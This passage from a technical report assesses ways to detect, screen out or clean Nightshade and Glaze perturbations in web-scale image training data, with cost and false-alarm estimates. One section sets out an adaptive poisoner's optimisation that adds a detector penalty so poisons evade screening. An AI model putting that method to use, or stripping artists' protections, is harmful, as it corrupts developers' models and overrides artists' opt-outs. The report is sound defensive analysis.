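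The web also contains many altered images that are not concept poisons. Pleimling and colleagues counted more than 30 papers at leading conferences and journals since 2024 on protecting images with small perturbations. Some of these methods hide a watermark in the image, and others prevent face recognition, block deepfakes or let owners trace the use of their pictures. A detector that responds to perturbations in general might discard all these protected images. It might also discard grainy photographs, as LightShed's response to plain noise suggests. The developer should include watermarked and grainy pictures among the clean examples.

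Recall could also vary with the kind of picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* summarises earlier research on removing perturbations, in which they were better hidden in heavily textured artworks than in pictures with flat areas of colour. An average of 99.98 percent could therefore include a lower rate for, say, dense oil paintings, but with an average that high, such pictures would have to be a small part of the test.

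Many Nightshade images on the web may also contain a second perturbation from Glaze, because the Nightshade team's download page has advice for artists whose style people might copy to apply both tools before posting. LightShed's internal features for these images overlap with those for images treated only with Glaze, so a developer who wants to separate concept poisons from style protection would need images treated with both in the training set.

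### Known tools at unfamiliar settings

Pleimling and colleagues retested LightShed on Mist, which disrupts the steps by which a diffusion model removes noise. They altered 100 pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them with LightShed, and used them in groups of five to teach a generator a new word for "cat". Participants compared the generator's output with what it produced after learning from unaltered pictures, and preferred the latter in more than 85 percent of pairs. The researchers concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist.

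Another result from the same study makes that conclusion doubtful. When the researchers left Mist in place, participants showed no significant preference for the results from unaltered cats. Mist seems to have done little visible harm in this test, so LightShed's subtraction probably damaged the pictures. But with only about 20 pairs for each treatment, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of Mist.

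The researchers also ran LightShed at 256 by 256 pixels instead of 512 by 512, which may have made its estimates worse. They probably understood the method, since one of them, Murtuza Jadliwala, had also worked on LightShed. The experiment therefore suggests that training a detector on a tool may not be enough if the picture's size or the tool's settings change.

It does not show whether detection got worse, because the researchers treated every image as poisoned and skipped the entropy test. A detector can also tolerate a poorer estimate than a purifier can, because it only needs the estimate to be clearly different from a blank, while a purifier needs it to match the perturbation closely. A scraper that discards flagged images avoids the damage caused by subtracting a bad estimate.

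### Can it recognise a tool it has never trained on?

Foerster and colleagues write that LightShed generalises across techniques, so that a single model can recognise poisoned images. This could mean that one network can learn to recognise the output of several tools, or that a network trained on some tools can recognise images altered with others. According to the Cambridge press release, LightShed identifies images altered with known techniques, which is a narrower claim. Pleimling and colleagues used a network trained on Mist, so their test did not involve an unseen tool either.

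The overlay test is some evidence that LightShed responds to more than the tools in its training set, though LightShed missed the coarse noise completely. Pleimling and colleagues recommend low-frequency perturbations, which are coarse patterns, as a promising direction for future protection tools. They base this on VINE, a low-frequency watermark. A decoder still found the watermark in 72 percent of the pictures after they cleaned them with SDXL, the most effective of four open models. A low-frequency poison might evade a detector that depends on fine detail.

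Cropping 0.7 percent of the picture destroyed VINE's watermark. A coarse perturbation may also be more visible than a fine one in a smooth sky, and a poisoner would still have to find coarse changes that move the latent far enough without exceeding the limit on visible change.

A more immediate problem is that poisons for current generators would probably have to target newer encoders than the 2024 tool does. Changing the encoder changes the calculation and may change the traces it leaves. A detector trained only on the 2024 tool could then reliably find old poisons that no longer do much harm but miss many of the new, harmful ones.

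The developer knows which encoder its generator will use, and Nightshade's recipe is published, so the developer can compute poisons for that encoder and add them to the detector's training pairs. It can also vary the target concepts, the limit on visible change and the method of searching for δ. Such variety is probably more useful than many pictures from one version of one tool, though it is unknown how much is needed to catch an independent poisoner's work.

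Even a small number of unfamiliar poisons could be enough to corrupt a concept. Suppose 10,000 poisons target one concept, 9,500 from the public tool and 500 from a private program. A detector with LightShed's published recall would miss about two of the 9,500. If it could not recognise the private program's output at all, it would also miss the other 500. Its overall recall would still be 95 percent, but 500 poisons are enough to corrupt a concept with fewer than about 25,000 clean images.

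### What the tools' developers have done

Shawn Shan, one of Nightshade's developers, told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade* that companies might well find a way to filter out the poisoned images, but that artists would "also win" in that case because their work would no longer be in the training data. If a company instead subtracts the perturbation and trains on the cleaned images, artists who wanted to be left out will still have their work in the training data.

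LightShed's team told the tools' developers about the weaknesses it had found. As of July 2026, the Glaze team's list of known attacks included IMPRESS and the "noisy upscaler", but not LightShed. The noisy upscaler adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a model that removes noise. The Glaze team responded to it in 2024 with version 2.1 of Glaze. In a note on the attack, the team said that the attack's effect varied considerably between artists and styles, and that the new version gave stronger protection.

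A redesign of this kind may make an existing detector less accurate, but anyone can run the new version and collect new pairs. *GLEAN* (2024) did this with Glaze 2.1, training a network to remove that version's perturbations, and reports promising results. Redesigning a public tool therefore cannot defeat this kind of detector for long, unless the perturbations become too varied for a network to learn.

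The tools have changed little since LightShed appeared. Glaze was at version 2.2 in November 2026, which its developers announced mainly as an update for Nvidia's newer graphics cards. In May 2026, the newest version on Nightshade's download page was still 1.0.2, the bug fix from April 2024. Pairs made with that version should still match what most Nightshade users produce today.

LightShed's developers share its code only on request and only for research, but a company could build its own version from the published method. The two public poisoning tools have almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge, so their ordinary users could well be the main source of clean-caption poisons. A detector trained on those tools is much better suited to catching these users' poisons than those of a single skilled attacker.

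### Can a poisoner hide the traces without weakening the poison?

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that someone who poisons training data has to choose between making the attack hard to detect and making it hard to remove. They showed this for image classifiers, including CLIP used as a classifier, under attacks in which a hidden trigger makes the model choose a particular label. They did not study image generators.

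In their experiments, using more poisons made the false association more likely to survive attempts to repair the model, but also made the model's behaviour easier to recognise as abnormal. They repaired the models with a small set of trusted images, pushing the models' internal features away from those of a frozen copy while preserving accuracy on the trusted images. This worked against all the poisoning attacks they tested, with trusted sets equal to 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and 2.5 percent of ImageNet, and reduced accuracy by at most 2 percent.

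Some of this should carry over to Nightshade. Posting more poisons than necessary has a stronger effect on the concept, but also makes a jump in the number of images of that concept easier to notice. If the attacker posts too few, clean images may outweigh them. However, Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector examines a finished model, whereas LightShed examines one image at a time. A Nightshade image contains the same traces however many the attacker posts, so their result doesn't show whether a poisoner can hide those traces.

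The simplest way to hide poisoned images from the detector is to weaken the perturbation. A tighter limit on visible change leaves less for the detector to find, but it also moves the latent less, which makes each poison weaker. The attacker could compensate only by posting more of them. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe a similar tradeoff.

An adaptive attacker has another option, which is to include a detector in the calculation:

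minimise distance(E(x + δ), E(a)) + λ · D(x + δ), subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < 0.07

D is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the detector. The program searches for a perturbation that moves the dog's latent towards the cat's but leaves the detector's output close to blank.

Many different perturbations should produce the same latent. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, which the Stable Diffusion encoder reduces to 16,384. For very small changes, keeping the latent fixed imposes at most 16,384 conditions on the pixels, which leaves at least 770,048 independent ways to change them. Qwen-Image's larger latent of 65,536 values still leaves about 721,000. The attacker can therefore replace one perturbation with another that has the same effect on the generator but leaves different traces.

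So hiding the traces need not weaken the poison in principle, but in practice the limit on visible change rules out most of those alternatives. LightShed's researchers told Fast Company Middle East that poisons would have to be far more random to defeat their method, which could make the picture unrecognisable to people. That concern is reasonable if randomness is added to every image, but less convincing if an attacker optimises poisons to evade a particular detector. Wu and colleagues' mislabelling poisons got past a CLIP filter this way with little visible change.

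Pleimling and colleagues tested a related adaptation that worked less well for the person adding the perturbation. They included a cleaning model when calculating perturbations for UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces from deepfakes, so that each perturbation would take the cleaning into account. The model still removed the protection from 83 percent of 17 test images. The approach also failed for SIREN, a tool that marks pictures so that their owners can trace them. But withstanding a cleaning model is harder than passing a detector, because the perturbation has to remain in the picture after the model has redrawn it.

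The attacker also needs to know the detector, or build a similar one and hope that images that evade it also evade the original. A scraper can make this harder by keeping its detector private, training several detectors on different pairs, and flagging an image if any of them classifies it as poisoned. Flagging images this way would raise the false positive rate as well as recall.

Scrapers have an advantage over poisoners because scrapers can act later. A poisoner must choose a perturbation before posting a picture and cannot change copies already downloaded. The scraper can wait until shortly before training, collect examples from any tools released since the crawl, and screen the old images again with a newer detector.

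## How many clean images are lost for each poison caught?

In Nightshade's tests, the alignment filter discarded fewer than one clean image for each poison it caught. In a collection of 1.3 billion images with one attacked concept, a filter with the same recall and FPR would discard about 26,600 per poison, because poisons are far rarer on the web than they were in the tests.

### From a test set to a web crawl

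The loss depends on the detector and on the mix of images it screens:

clean images lost per poison caught = (FPR / recall) × (clean images screened / poisons among them)

The alignment filter and the training-loss filter that Shan and colleagues tested both had a recall of 47 percent at an FPR of 10 percent, so FPR / recall is 0.21 for each. The alignment filter's precision of 63 percent implies that its test set had about 2.8 clean images per poison, and the loss filter's precision of 73 percent implies 1.7. In the alignment test on dirty-label poisons, the ratio of clean images to poisons was 0.9.

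Suppose instead that a developer has 1.3 billion image-text pairs, as many as *Mage-Flow* used. One concept appears in 520,000 of them, or 0.04 percent, and an attacker has added 2 percent of that number, or 10,400 poisons. The collection has about 125,000 clean images for every poison. Either filter would catch about 4,900 poisons and discard 130 million clean images, nearly as many as are in Mage-Flow's whole fine-tuning set. The filter's precision would be about 0.004 percent.

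The developer would get little in return, because the attacker could offset the filter by posting about 1.7 times as many poisons. At Nightshade's 94 seconds per image, one graphics card could make the extra 7,300 poisons in about eight days.

Precision improves when more people attack. If 250 concepts of this size each had 2 percent poisons, the filter would still discard 130 million clean images, but it would catch 1.2 million poisons, or one for every 106 clean images lost. For a single attack on a rare concept, with 5,000 clean images and 100 poisons, the filter would catch 47 poisons and lose 2.8 million clean images for each one.

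### Screening only the attacked concept

If the developer knows which concept is under attack, it can apply the filter only to that concept's images. The filter then discards 52,000 clean images to catch the same 4,900 poisons, a precision of about 9 percent. The precision is the same for any concept, common or rare, if 2 percent of its images are poisons.

| What the developer screens | Clean images lost | Clean images lost per poison caught |
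|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 130 million | 26,600 |
| 100 suspected concepts of equal size, one of them attacked | 5.2 million | 1,060 |
| The attacked concept | 52,000 | 11 |

A developer who knows the targeted concept can also accept a much looser threshold. If alignment scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, a filter that discards half of the concept's clean images would catch about 89 percent of the poisons. The attacker would then need more than four times as many poisons as without the filter. The developer would lose 260,000 clean images, only 0.02 percent of the collection, but the model would have half as many pictures from which to learn the word. The developer could even limit the concept's images to copies downloaded before Nightshade's release in January 2024.

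Finding the targeted concept is the hard part, even with caption counts or a small trial model. The poisons also affect related words, so the developer might have to screen the whole group. An attack on a rare word with 100 images may leave no sign before training.

### Joining two filters

A developer could run the alignment filter and the loss filter together and discard any image that either one flags. If the filters' errors were independent, 28 percent of poisons (0.53 × 0.53) would escape both filters, and 81 percent of clean images (0.9 × 0.9) would pass both. Alternatively, the developer could discard only the images that both filters flag.

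| Rule | Recall | FPR | Poisons left out of 300 | Clean images lost per poison caught, whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 47% | 10% | 159 | 26,600 |
| Discard if either flags | 72% | 19% | 84 | 33,000 |
| Discard if both flag | 22% | 1% | 234 | 5,700 |

Discarding every image that either filter flags nearly halves the number of surviving poisons, but the 84 that remain are still dangerous in a small training run, where 50 were often enough for an attack to succeed. The second filter also discards more clean images per poison caught than the first, because the first has already removed many of the poisons that the second flags. In the example collection, the second filter catches another 2,600 poisons and discards another 117 million clean images, or about 45,000 for each poison.

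Part of the gain comes from discarding more images. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single filter with its threshold loosened to a 19 percent FPR would already catch about 63 percent of the poisons. Adding the two scores should work better than applying a separate threshold to each, because an image with slightly raised scores on both filters can then cross the combined threshold. If the scores were independent, their sum would catch about 66 percent of poisons at a 10 percent FPR and about 80 percent at a 19 percent FPR.

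The filters are probably not independent, however, because both compare the same image with the same caption. A useless caption, such as a product number, tends to give a clean image both a low alignment score and a high loss. If the false alarms overlap in this way, the combined FPR will be below 19 percent, and the developer will lose fewer clean images. But the filters may also catch the same poisons, such as those with the largest perturbations or those made from photographs that already matched their captions poorly. If they caught exactly the same ones, recall would stay at 47 percent.

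A developer could measure the overlap by running both filters on 300 known poisons. If the filters are independent, they should both flag about 66 of the same images. If they both flagged 100, the combined recall would be about 61 percent instead of 72 percent. The overlap among clean images can differ, so the developer would have to count it separately.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Foerster and colleagues found no false alarms in their test of LightShed, but the true FPR may still be above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that a detector raises no false alarm on n randomly chosen clean images is

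(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when fn is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, a test with no false alarms therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the example collection, in which LightShed would catch nearly all 10,400 poisons.

| Clean images tested without a false alarm | Highest FPR still plausible | Clean images lost out of 1.3 billion, at most | Lost per poison caught, at most |
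|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9 million | 375 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 975,000 | 94 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 39,000 | 4 |
| 375,000 | 0.0008% | 10,400 | 1 |

LightShed's recall figure suggests a test with at least about 4,000 poisoned images. If the test included an equal number of clean images, LightShed's precision in the example could be as low as 1 percent. Even at that precision, the developer would lose fewer than one clean image in a thousand. For a developer with plenty of data, the total loss of clean images matters more than the precision.

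The rule also holds only if the test images are a random sample of what the detector will screen. Suppose 1 percent of the images in the example collection were grainy, and LightShed flagged 77 percent of them, as it did with plain noise in the Davis team's overlay test. It would then discard 10 million clean images, about ten times the bound for a test of 4,000. A random sample of 4,000 clean images from that collection would include about 40 grainy ones and produce about 31 false alarms, so a test with no false alarms must have used a smaller share of grainy images.

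Raising LightShed's entropy threshold, which is about 0.07 according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, might not help. The estimates for plain noise had an average entropy of 2.4, compared with 1.3 for Nightshade's perturbation, so a threshold high enough to spare most noisy pictures would probably let most poisons through. Fainter noise is less of a problem. Across all six kinds of noise in the test, LightShed flagged 31 percent of overlays at the weakest strength and 72 percent at medium strengths. Real film grain may be fainter still, and the test used only one base picture.

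A developer can measure the false positive rate on a much larger scale by using old data. LAION-5B dates from 2022, before anyone could download Nightshade or Glaze, so nearly every image from it that the detector flags is a false alarm. The developer would need copies saved at that time, because the pictures at many of the dataset's web addresses have since changed. Ten million old images would be enough to detect a rate of less than one in a million. Newer kinds of image, such as the output of recent generators, would need a separate test.

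### Which clean images go missing?

Losing a random tenth of a collection would probably do little harm. Under the tenfold rule that Udandarao and colleagues found, losing 10 percent of a concept's images lowers performance about a twentieth as much as losing 90 percent does, and losing 40 percent lowers it about a fifth as much.

False alarms are more common for some kinds of images than others. Shan and colleagues expect a loss filter's false alarms to harm the model by removing unusual images. For example, a filter with an average FPR of 10 percent could remove 8 percent of clean ordinary photographs but 40 percent of clean images of a rare style of embroidery.

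This expectation is plausible, but a search found no experiment that measured how a poison filter's false alarms affect a generator. The nearest evidence is the MOSS-Image team's test of ordinary quality filters, which hurt the rendering of text far more than some other abilities. The filtering removed 57 percent of the images, so the result may overstate the damage from a filter that removes 10 percent. It still suggests that developers should check the loss separately for each concept, style and type of image.

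LightShed would make errors on different images, such as grainy photographs rather than pictures of rare subjects. For a developer who wants to find only concept poisons, pictures protected with Glaze are also false alarms, and they come largely from working artists. Two-thirds of 203 visual artists surveyed reported using Glaze, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*. Discarding every flagged picture could therefore remove much of some illustrators' recent work while keeping the work of others who use no protection.

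Some of that work would never reach the detector. In the same survey, 60 percent of the artists had cut back on what they share online, and 51 percent shared only low-resolution images, many of which would be smaller than a curation pipeline's minimum size.

### How common are protected images?

A search found no measurement of the share of images on the web that contain a Nightshade or Glaze perturbation. The download count on LightShed's project page is a poor guide to this share, because a person may download a tool several times and may then use it on no images or on a whole portfolio. The artist survey counts people instead of images, and most images on the web are not by professional artists.

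Precision depends heavily on the share of images that are protected. At an FPR of 0.075 percent, LightShed's precision would be 1 percent if the 10,400 poisons were the only protected images in the collection. It would rise to about 12 percent if one image in 10,000 were protected, or 130,000 in all, and to 57 percent if one in 1,000 were.

A developer could estimate the share by running one detector on an old crawl and a new one. The old crawl gives the FPR, and the share of protected images in the new crawl is then

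share = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If the detector flagged 0.075 percent of the old images and 0.175 percent of the new ones, about 0.1 percent of the new crawl would be protected. The estimate would be too high if the new crawl also contained more grainy or AI-generated images that set off the detector. It would be too low if the detector missed images protected with newer tools.

### Cleaning flagged images instead of discarding them

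A false alarm does less harm if the developer keeps the flagged image in some form, for example by training on it with an empty caption. The image could still help the model learn what pictures look like in general, but it would not teach the model to link a cat-like latent to the word "dog". This is untested, and it would not help the model learn a rare word from wrongly flagged clean images.

LightShed can instead subtract the perturbation it estimates. The University of Cambridge describes the result as the image's "original, unprotected form". That may be roughly accurate for a Nightshade image, but a falsely flagged picture has no perturbation to remove. If LightShed has mistaken film grain for poison, subtracting its estimate will remove or distort some of the grain. The picture would probably still be a usable example of a dog, but a poorer example of grainy photography.

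General image-editing models can also clean pictures. Pleimling and colleagues used one, GPT-4o, on the cat pictures in their Mist test. Participants usually found that a generator trained on the results produced more convincing cats than one trained on the unprotected originals. GPT-4o redraws the whole picture, though, and can change its details. This hardly matters for a picture of a common animal, but it could erase the features that make an unusual painting worth including. In another of the group's experiments, GPT-4o's safety filter blocked 9 of 100 harmless pictures.

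Gentler cleaning leaves more of the perturbation behind. The same researchers used the image generator FLUX at three strengths to remove a watermark called PRC. They used SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, to measure how much of each picture's structure survived.

| Cleaning strength | Watermarks still detectable | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.89 |
| 0.15 | 26% | 0.78 |
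| 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.70 |

The right strength may be different for Nightshade poisons than for watermarks. But a developer who cleans 130 million flagged images to neutralise 4,900 poisons would be making the same trade-off on images that were almost all unpoisoned.

### A detected poison as a do-not-train mark

Shan and colleagues argue that a poison can serve its purpose even when a developer detects it. If the developer discards every image in which it finds the perturbation, the perturbation works as a do-not-train mark. On this view, the developer loses only images it was not entitled to use.

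This works only if the detector identifies the mark reliably. The alignment and loss filters would miss more than half of the marked images and discard thousands of unmarked ones for each marked image they caught. LightShed is much closer to reliable, but it would also exclude images from some people who never asked to be excluded, such as a photographer who likes grainy film and wants their work to be seen.

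Artists and publishers have more explicit ways to opt out. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news media standards body IPTC, explains that EU copyright law requires an opt-out from data mining to be machine-readable. In March 2026, the IPTC recommended thirteen techniques to publishers. A common one is a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that a site's owner wants to keep out, so a program can read the opt-out without having to infer the owner's wishes. But artists who post on someone else's site usually cannot edit its robots.txt file, and the file does not follow a picture that another person copies elsewhere. A perturbation stays in the copied picture as long as it survives compression and resizing.

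The argument's weak point is that a developer who can find the mark may also be able to erase it. Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent. Whether a developer discards a flagged picture or cleans it will probably depend on how easily the picture can be replaced. Discarding 10,400 photographs of dogs would barely shrink a collection of 1.3 billion, so an ordinary Nightshade user who posts such photographs has a good chance of being left out. An illustrator with a sought-after style has a smaller chance, because a developer would most want to clean and keep that illustrator's pictures.

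## What would it cost to screen or clean every image?

Running a trained detector over 1.3 billion images would cost something like $1 million in computing time. Cleaning them all with DiffPure, a diffusion-based method, would take one graphics card about 1,850 years at the speed Wu and colleagues report.

### What each test costs

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU-hours on MONET's 103.8 million images. Recaptioning took about 79 percent, and the filters for image size, source and watermarks took another 14 percent. Deduplication, synthetic images, and the embeddings and latents took 2 to 3 percent each.

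Mage-Flow's collection of 1.3 billion images is 12.5 times as large as MONET. The last two columns of the table are extrapolations that scale up measured costs in proportion to collection size. The price of $4 per GPU-hour is what it cost to train the first Stable Diffusion.

| Test or treatment | Measured cost | GPU-hours for 1.3 billion images | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment scores from stored vectors | One cosine similarity per pair | Almost none | Almost nothing |
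| Local density in random batches | 1 GPU-hour per 2.3 million pairs | 570 | $2,300 |
| New embeddings and latents | 3,500–5,250 GPU-hours for MONET | 44,000–66,000 | $180,000–$260,000 |
| Training loss, 50 measurements | 0.45 seconds per image | 160,000 | $650,000 |
| Trained detector | 24,500 GPU-hours for MONET's size, source and watermark filters | 310,000 | $1.2 million |
| Commercial captions | $0.60–$1.50 per 1,000 | – | $0.8–$2 million |
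| Several open captioners | 138,000 GPU-hours for MONET | 1.7 million | $6.9 million |
| DiffPure | 45 seconds per image | 16 million | $65 million |

These figures are rough, partly because the measurements come from different processors, some of which rent for much less than $4 an hour. The row for a trained detector uses the time measured for MONET's filters because a watermark detector runs a network over every image, as LightShed does. A small, well-optimised poison detector could be several times faster.

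A pipeline that already filters by image-text alignment has the CLIP vectors needed for screening, and MONET includes a CLIP vector with every image. Most developers already recaption their images, so comparing the new caption with the scraped one adds little cost. A developer who wants a second captioner as a check must either pay for Microsoft's or Google's service, at the 2025 prices that Wu and colleagues give, or use GPU-hours to run one.

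The loss estimate uses the speed of an early Stable Diffusion model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, while Qwen-Image has 20 billion. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, scoring the collection with a model of that size would take more than 3 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as long as recaptioning it. Comparing the loss with and without the caption would double that time. This much compute is hard to justify because the loss filter caught no more of Nightshade's poisons than the alignment score, which takes almost no compute.

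### How neighbour search grows

Huang and colleagues scored CC3M for local density in 15 minutes on four A100 processors. That time appears to include computing the images' features, which implies a rate of about 640 images per second on each processor. MONET's embeddings and latents were computed at only 5 to 8 images per second, probably because the work used larger images and several networks, some of them much larger. A developer who needs only CLIP vectors could therefore pay far less than the table's third row suggests.

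The 15 minutes don't include the roughly 100 GPU-hours it took to train the CLIP model that computes the features. At the same rate, training one on 1.3 billion pairs would take 57,000 GPU-hours. Using an existing CLIP model would avoid this training, but Huang and colleagues' method relies on a model that has learned the backdoor.

Because the method compares each image only with a random batch of 2,048 pairs, the compute it needs should grow in proportion to the size of the collection. Huang and colleagues' estimates fit this, at 16 GPU-hours to run all their detectors on CC3M and 64 on CC12M, which is nominally about four times as large.

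When every image is compared with every other, doubling the collection quadruples the work. For 1.3 billion images, that means 1.7 billion billion comparisons, about 635,000 times as many as with random batches. Huang and colleagues warn that using a whole large dataset can be prohibitively expensive. But each comparison is simple, and with vectors of 1,024 numbers, an A100 at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second would need about 3,100 hours. A real program would run several times slower, but a large company could still afford it.

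Two methods make finding neighbours cheaper. Aubin and colleagues used FAISS, a search library that builds an index of the vectors, to find near-copies for MONET. A developer can also group images by caption first, then search within each concept. A concept with 520,000 images needs only 270 billion comparisons, which take an A100 a few seconds at top speed. Price is therefore no reason to avoid this search, although Nightshade's poisons may not stand out within a concept.

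### Staged screening

A developer can save money by letting a cheap test decide which images an expensive one examines. If the cheap test costs c₁ per image and passes on a share s of the images to a second test that costs c₂, then

average cost per image = c₁ + s × c₂

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of poisons that the cheap test sends to the expensive test, and r₂ is the share of those that the expensive test catches. Poisons that the cheap test misses never reach the expensive one, so overall recall cannot exceed r₁.

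The safest way to reduce screening is to run the detector after the filters that discard images anyway. Aubin and colleagues, for example, filtered by size and aesthetic score before starting the compute-intensive steps. At the table's rate, a trained detector would need about 660,000 GPU-hours for the 2.8 billion images before that filtering and 21,000 for the 91 million after it. Skipping the discarded images loses no recall that matters, because they cannot poison the model.

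Using alignment scores to choose which images the detector examines is riskier. The next table shows the results for an attack with 10,400 poisons when a detector with LightShed's published recall examines the selected images. The 47 percent comes from Shan and colleagues' test, and the two figures below it assume the same bell curves as before.

| Share of images passed to the detector | Share of poisons passed on | Detector's GPU-hours | Poisons missed |
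|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 31,000 | 5,500 |
| 50% | 89% | 155,000 | 1,200 |
| 75% | 97% | 230,000 | 300 |
| 100% | 100% | 310,000 | 2 |

Forwarding only a tenth of the images saves about $1.1 million, but the attacker could compensate by posting 19,600 poisons instead of 10,400, which takes one graphics card another ten days. Forwarding half is more sensible because the attacker would then need about 90,000 poisons and the developer would still save $600,000.

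Screening a random sample first would not show whether the whole collection needs screening. The detector would need about 240 GPU-hours to screen one million images, and that sample would contain only eight of the 10,400 poisons. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.075 percent would also flag about 750 clean images.

### Cleaning every image

Purification treats every image, so it doesn't require identifying the poisons first. Wu and colleagues needed more than 26 days to purify 50,000 images with DiffPure on one TITAN RTX, an older graphics card. Even with 1,000 cards, each ten times as fast, purifying 1.3 billion images would take nearly ten weeks.

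Some images would also no longer be useful after cleaning. If the captions got worse by as much as they did in Wu and colleagues' test, more than 325 million pairs would fall below an alignment cut-off of 0.2. To defend against a clean-caption poison, the developer also has to train on the cleaned images, so the generator would learn from images that have lost detail.

Pleimling and colleagues tested a simpler approach, giving ordinary image generators a protected picture and a prompt such as "Denoise the image". The open models compress the picture into a latent, add some noise, and then remove the noise, guided by the prompt. The table compares FLUX, one of these open models, with DiffPure on four protections.

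| Protection | What the figures measure | No cleaning | DiffPure | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces still safe from deepfake editing | 100% | 52% | 24% |
| PRC | Watermarks still detectable | 100% | 28% | 26% |
| VINE | Watermarks still detectable | 100% | 99% | 88% |
| SIREN | Generated pictures still traceable to the training images | 100% | 10% | 2% |

FLUX also preserved much more of the PRC pictures' structure, with an SSIM of 0.78 compared with 0.31 for DiffPure.

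The remaining two protections were Mist and Tree-Ring, which is another watermark. In one test of Mist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 protected pictures by Van Gogh. A CLIP classifier then ranked his style among its top three guesses for only 1 percent of the generated images. That share rose to 48 percent after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised method that uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide, and to 75 percent after cleaning with FLUX.

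Noisy upscaling, which the Glaze team answered with version 2.1, adds noise to a picture and then runs it through a Stable Diffusion model trained to enlarge noisy pictures. The model removes the added noise and some of the perturbation with it. Without the added noise, it does not remove the perturbation. In the Mist test on cats, participants still found pictures from a generator trained on the upscaled images less detailed and less realistic than those from one trained on unprotected cat pictures.

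None of these experiments included Nightshade. The SIREN and Mist tests measured what a model learned from cleaned pictures, but not whether a cleaned poison could still change the meaning of a word. *COPYRIGHTMETER* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared five purification methods, including DiffPure and JPEG compression, on five tools that protect images with perturbations, including Glaze and Mist but not Nightshade. It found that Mist gave only limited protection against DiffPure, although earlier work had reported that Mist resisted purification well.

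The results may not carry over, because a latent generator has to encode the picture before it can clean it. If its encoder resembles the one that the poisoner targeted, the cleaning starts from a cat-like latent and may draw cat features into the dog. Something similar happened to the Glaze-protected Monet, whose reconstruction contained traces of Cubism. A cleaner should be safer if it uses a different encoder or, like DiffPure, works directly on pixels.

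Cleaning with a fast generator might cost little more than screening. Aubin and colleagues made 14.3 million synthetic images in roughly 3,500 to 5,250 GPU-hours, or about one second per image. At that rate, cleaning 1.3 billion images would take 320,000 to 480,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.3 million to $1.9 million. The version of FLUX that Pleimling and colleagues used in their tests is larger than some of the generators Aubin and colleagues used, and may be slower.

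The stronger objection is that cleaning alters ordinary images. In the VINE test, pictures cleaned with FLUX differed from the originals by an average LPIPS of 0.15, and those cleaned with DiffPure by 0.58. Nightshade limits its own changes to 0.07. If these scores are comparable, cleaning the whole collection would alter its pictures, on average, at least twice as much as the poisoner altered 10,400 of them.

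Cleaning can also work in stages. Pleimling and colleagues found GPT-4o too expensive to use on every image, so they used it on some of the PRC-watermarked images on which FLUX had failed. Combining the two models' results lowered the share of detectable watermarks from 26 to 6 percent. They used a watermark detector to identify FLUX's failures, and a developer would similarly need a poison detector. If that detector flagged one million images, DiffPure could clean them in about 12,500 GPU-hours, for $50,000.

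### What the poisoner pays

Making 10,400 poisons at 94 seconds each takes one graphics card 11 days, or about 270 GPU-hours. At $4 an hour, that is $1,100. Making 100 poisons for an attack on a rare concept takes less than three hours. Nightshade's design keeps the cost down by reducing the number of poisons needed. When Shan and colleagues built poisons with Glaze's method instead, a successful attack needed 800 images, about as many as one using dirty-label poisons.

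Poisons that deceive a captioner are also cheap to test. Wu and colleagues' attack on commercial services took about five queries per image. At the services' prices, checking 10,400 images would cost between $31 and $78. An attacker who makes so few queries is also hard to spot, because existing detection methods look for thousands.

Screening the whole collection with a trained detector would take more than 1,000 times as much computing as this one attack. The gap narrows if poisoners target many concepts, because one screening covers them all. Attacks of the same size on 250 concepts would take about 68,000 GPU-hours. The poisoners also have to get their images scraped and past the ordinary filters.

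Screening every image would cost $1.2 million, twice as much as training the first Stable Diffusion. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the developer stands to lose. A small developer might reasonably screen only recent images or those linked to a few vulnerable concepts, while a company with a much larger training budget has little reason to economise.

### Using safer sources instead

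At $1.2 million for 1.3 billion images, screening costs about a tenth of a cent per image. Licensing would be a cheaper form of protection only if it cost less than that per image. Developers who buy licences for legal reasons may also get some protection if the supplier knows its contributors and stores the original files. But a licensed image can still be poisoned, because a photographer can run Nightshade on a picture before licensing it.

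An image's age is better evidence that it is free of Nightshade. About 11 million of MONET's images originally came from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr pictures published in 2016, long before Nightshade existed. A developer with a copy saved at the time can skip Nightshade screening for those pictures. But old copies lack newer subjects, so the developer would still have to screen recent images of those subjects.

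Synthetic images are another partial substitute. Aubin and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of real and generated images and measured FID, a score for how far a model's output differs from real images (lower is better). FID was 8.1 with only real images, 7.2 with 75 percent synthetic images and 15.0 with only synthetic images. The fully synthetic set also made the output less varied. A poisoned generator could pass on its false association, but the images it drew for "dog" would visibly show a cat, which an alignment filter can catch.

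For pictures from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would need access to many sites. But the rule would also reject many harmless pictures that appear on only one site, such as the blog photograph of Biscuit. It would probably hurt rare concepts most, because they have few images to begin with.

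### What integrity checks can catch

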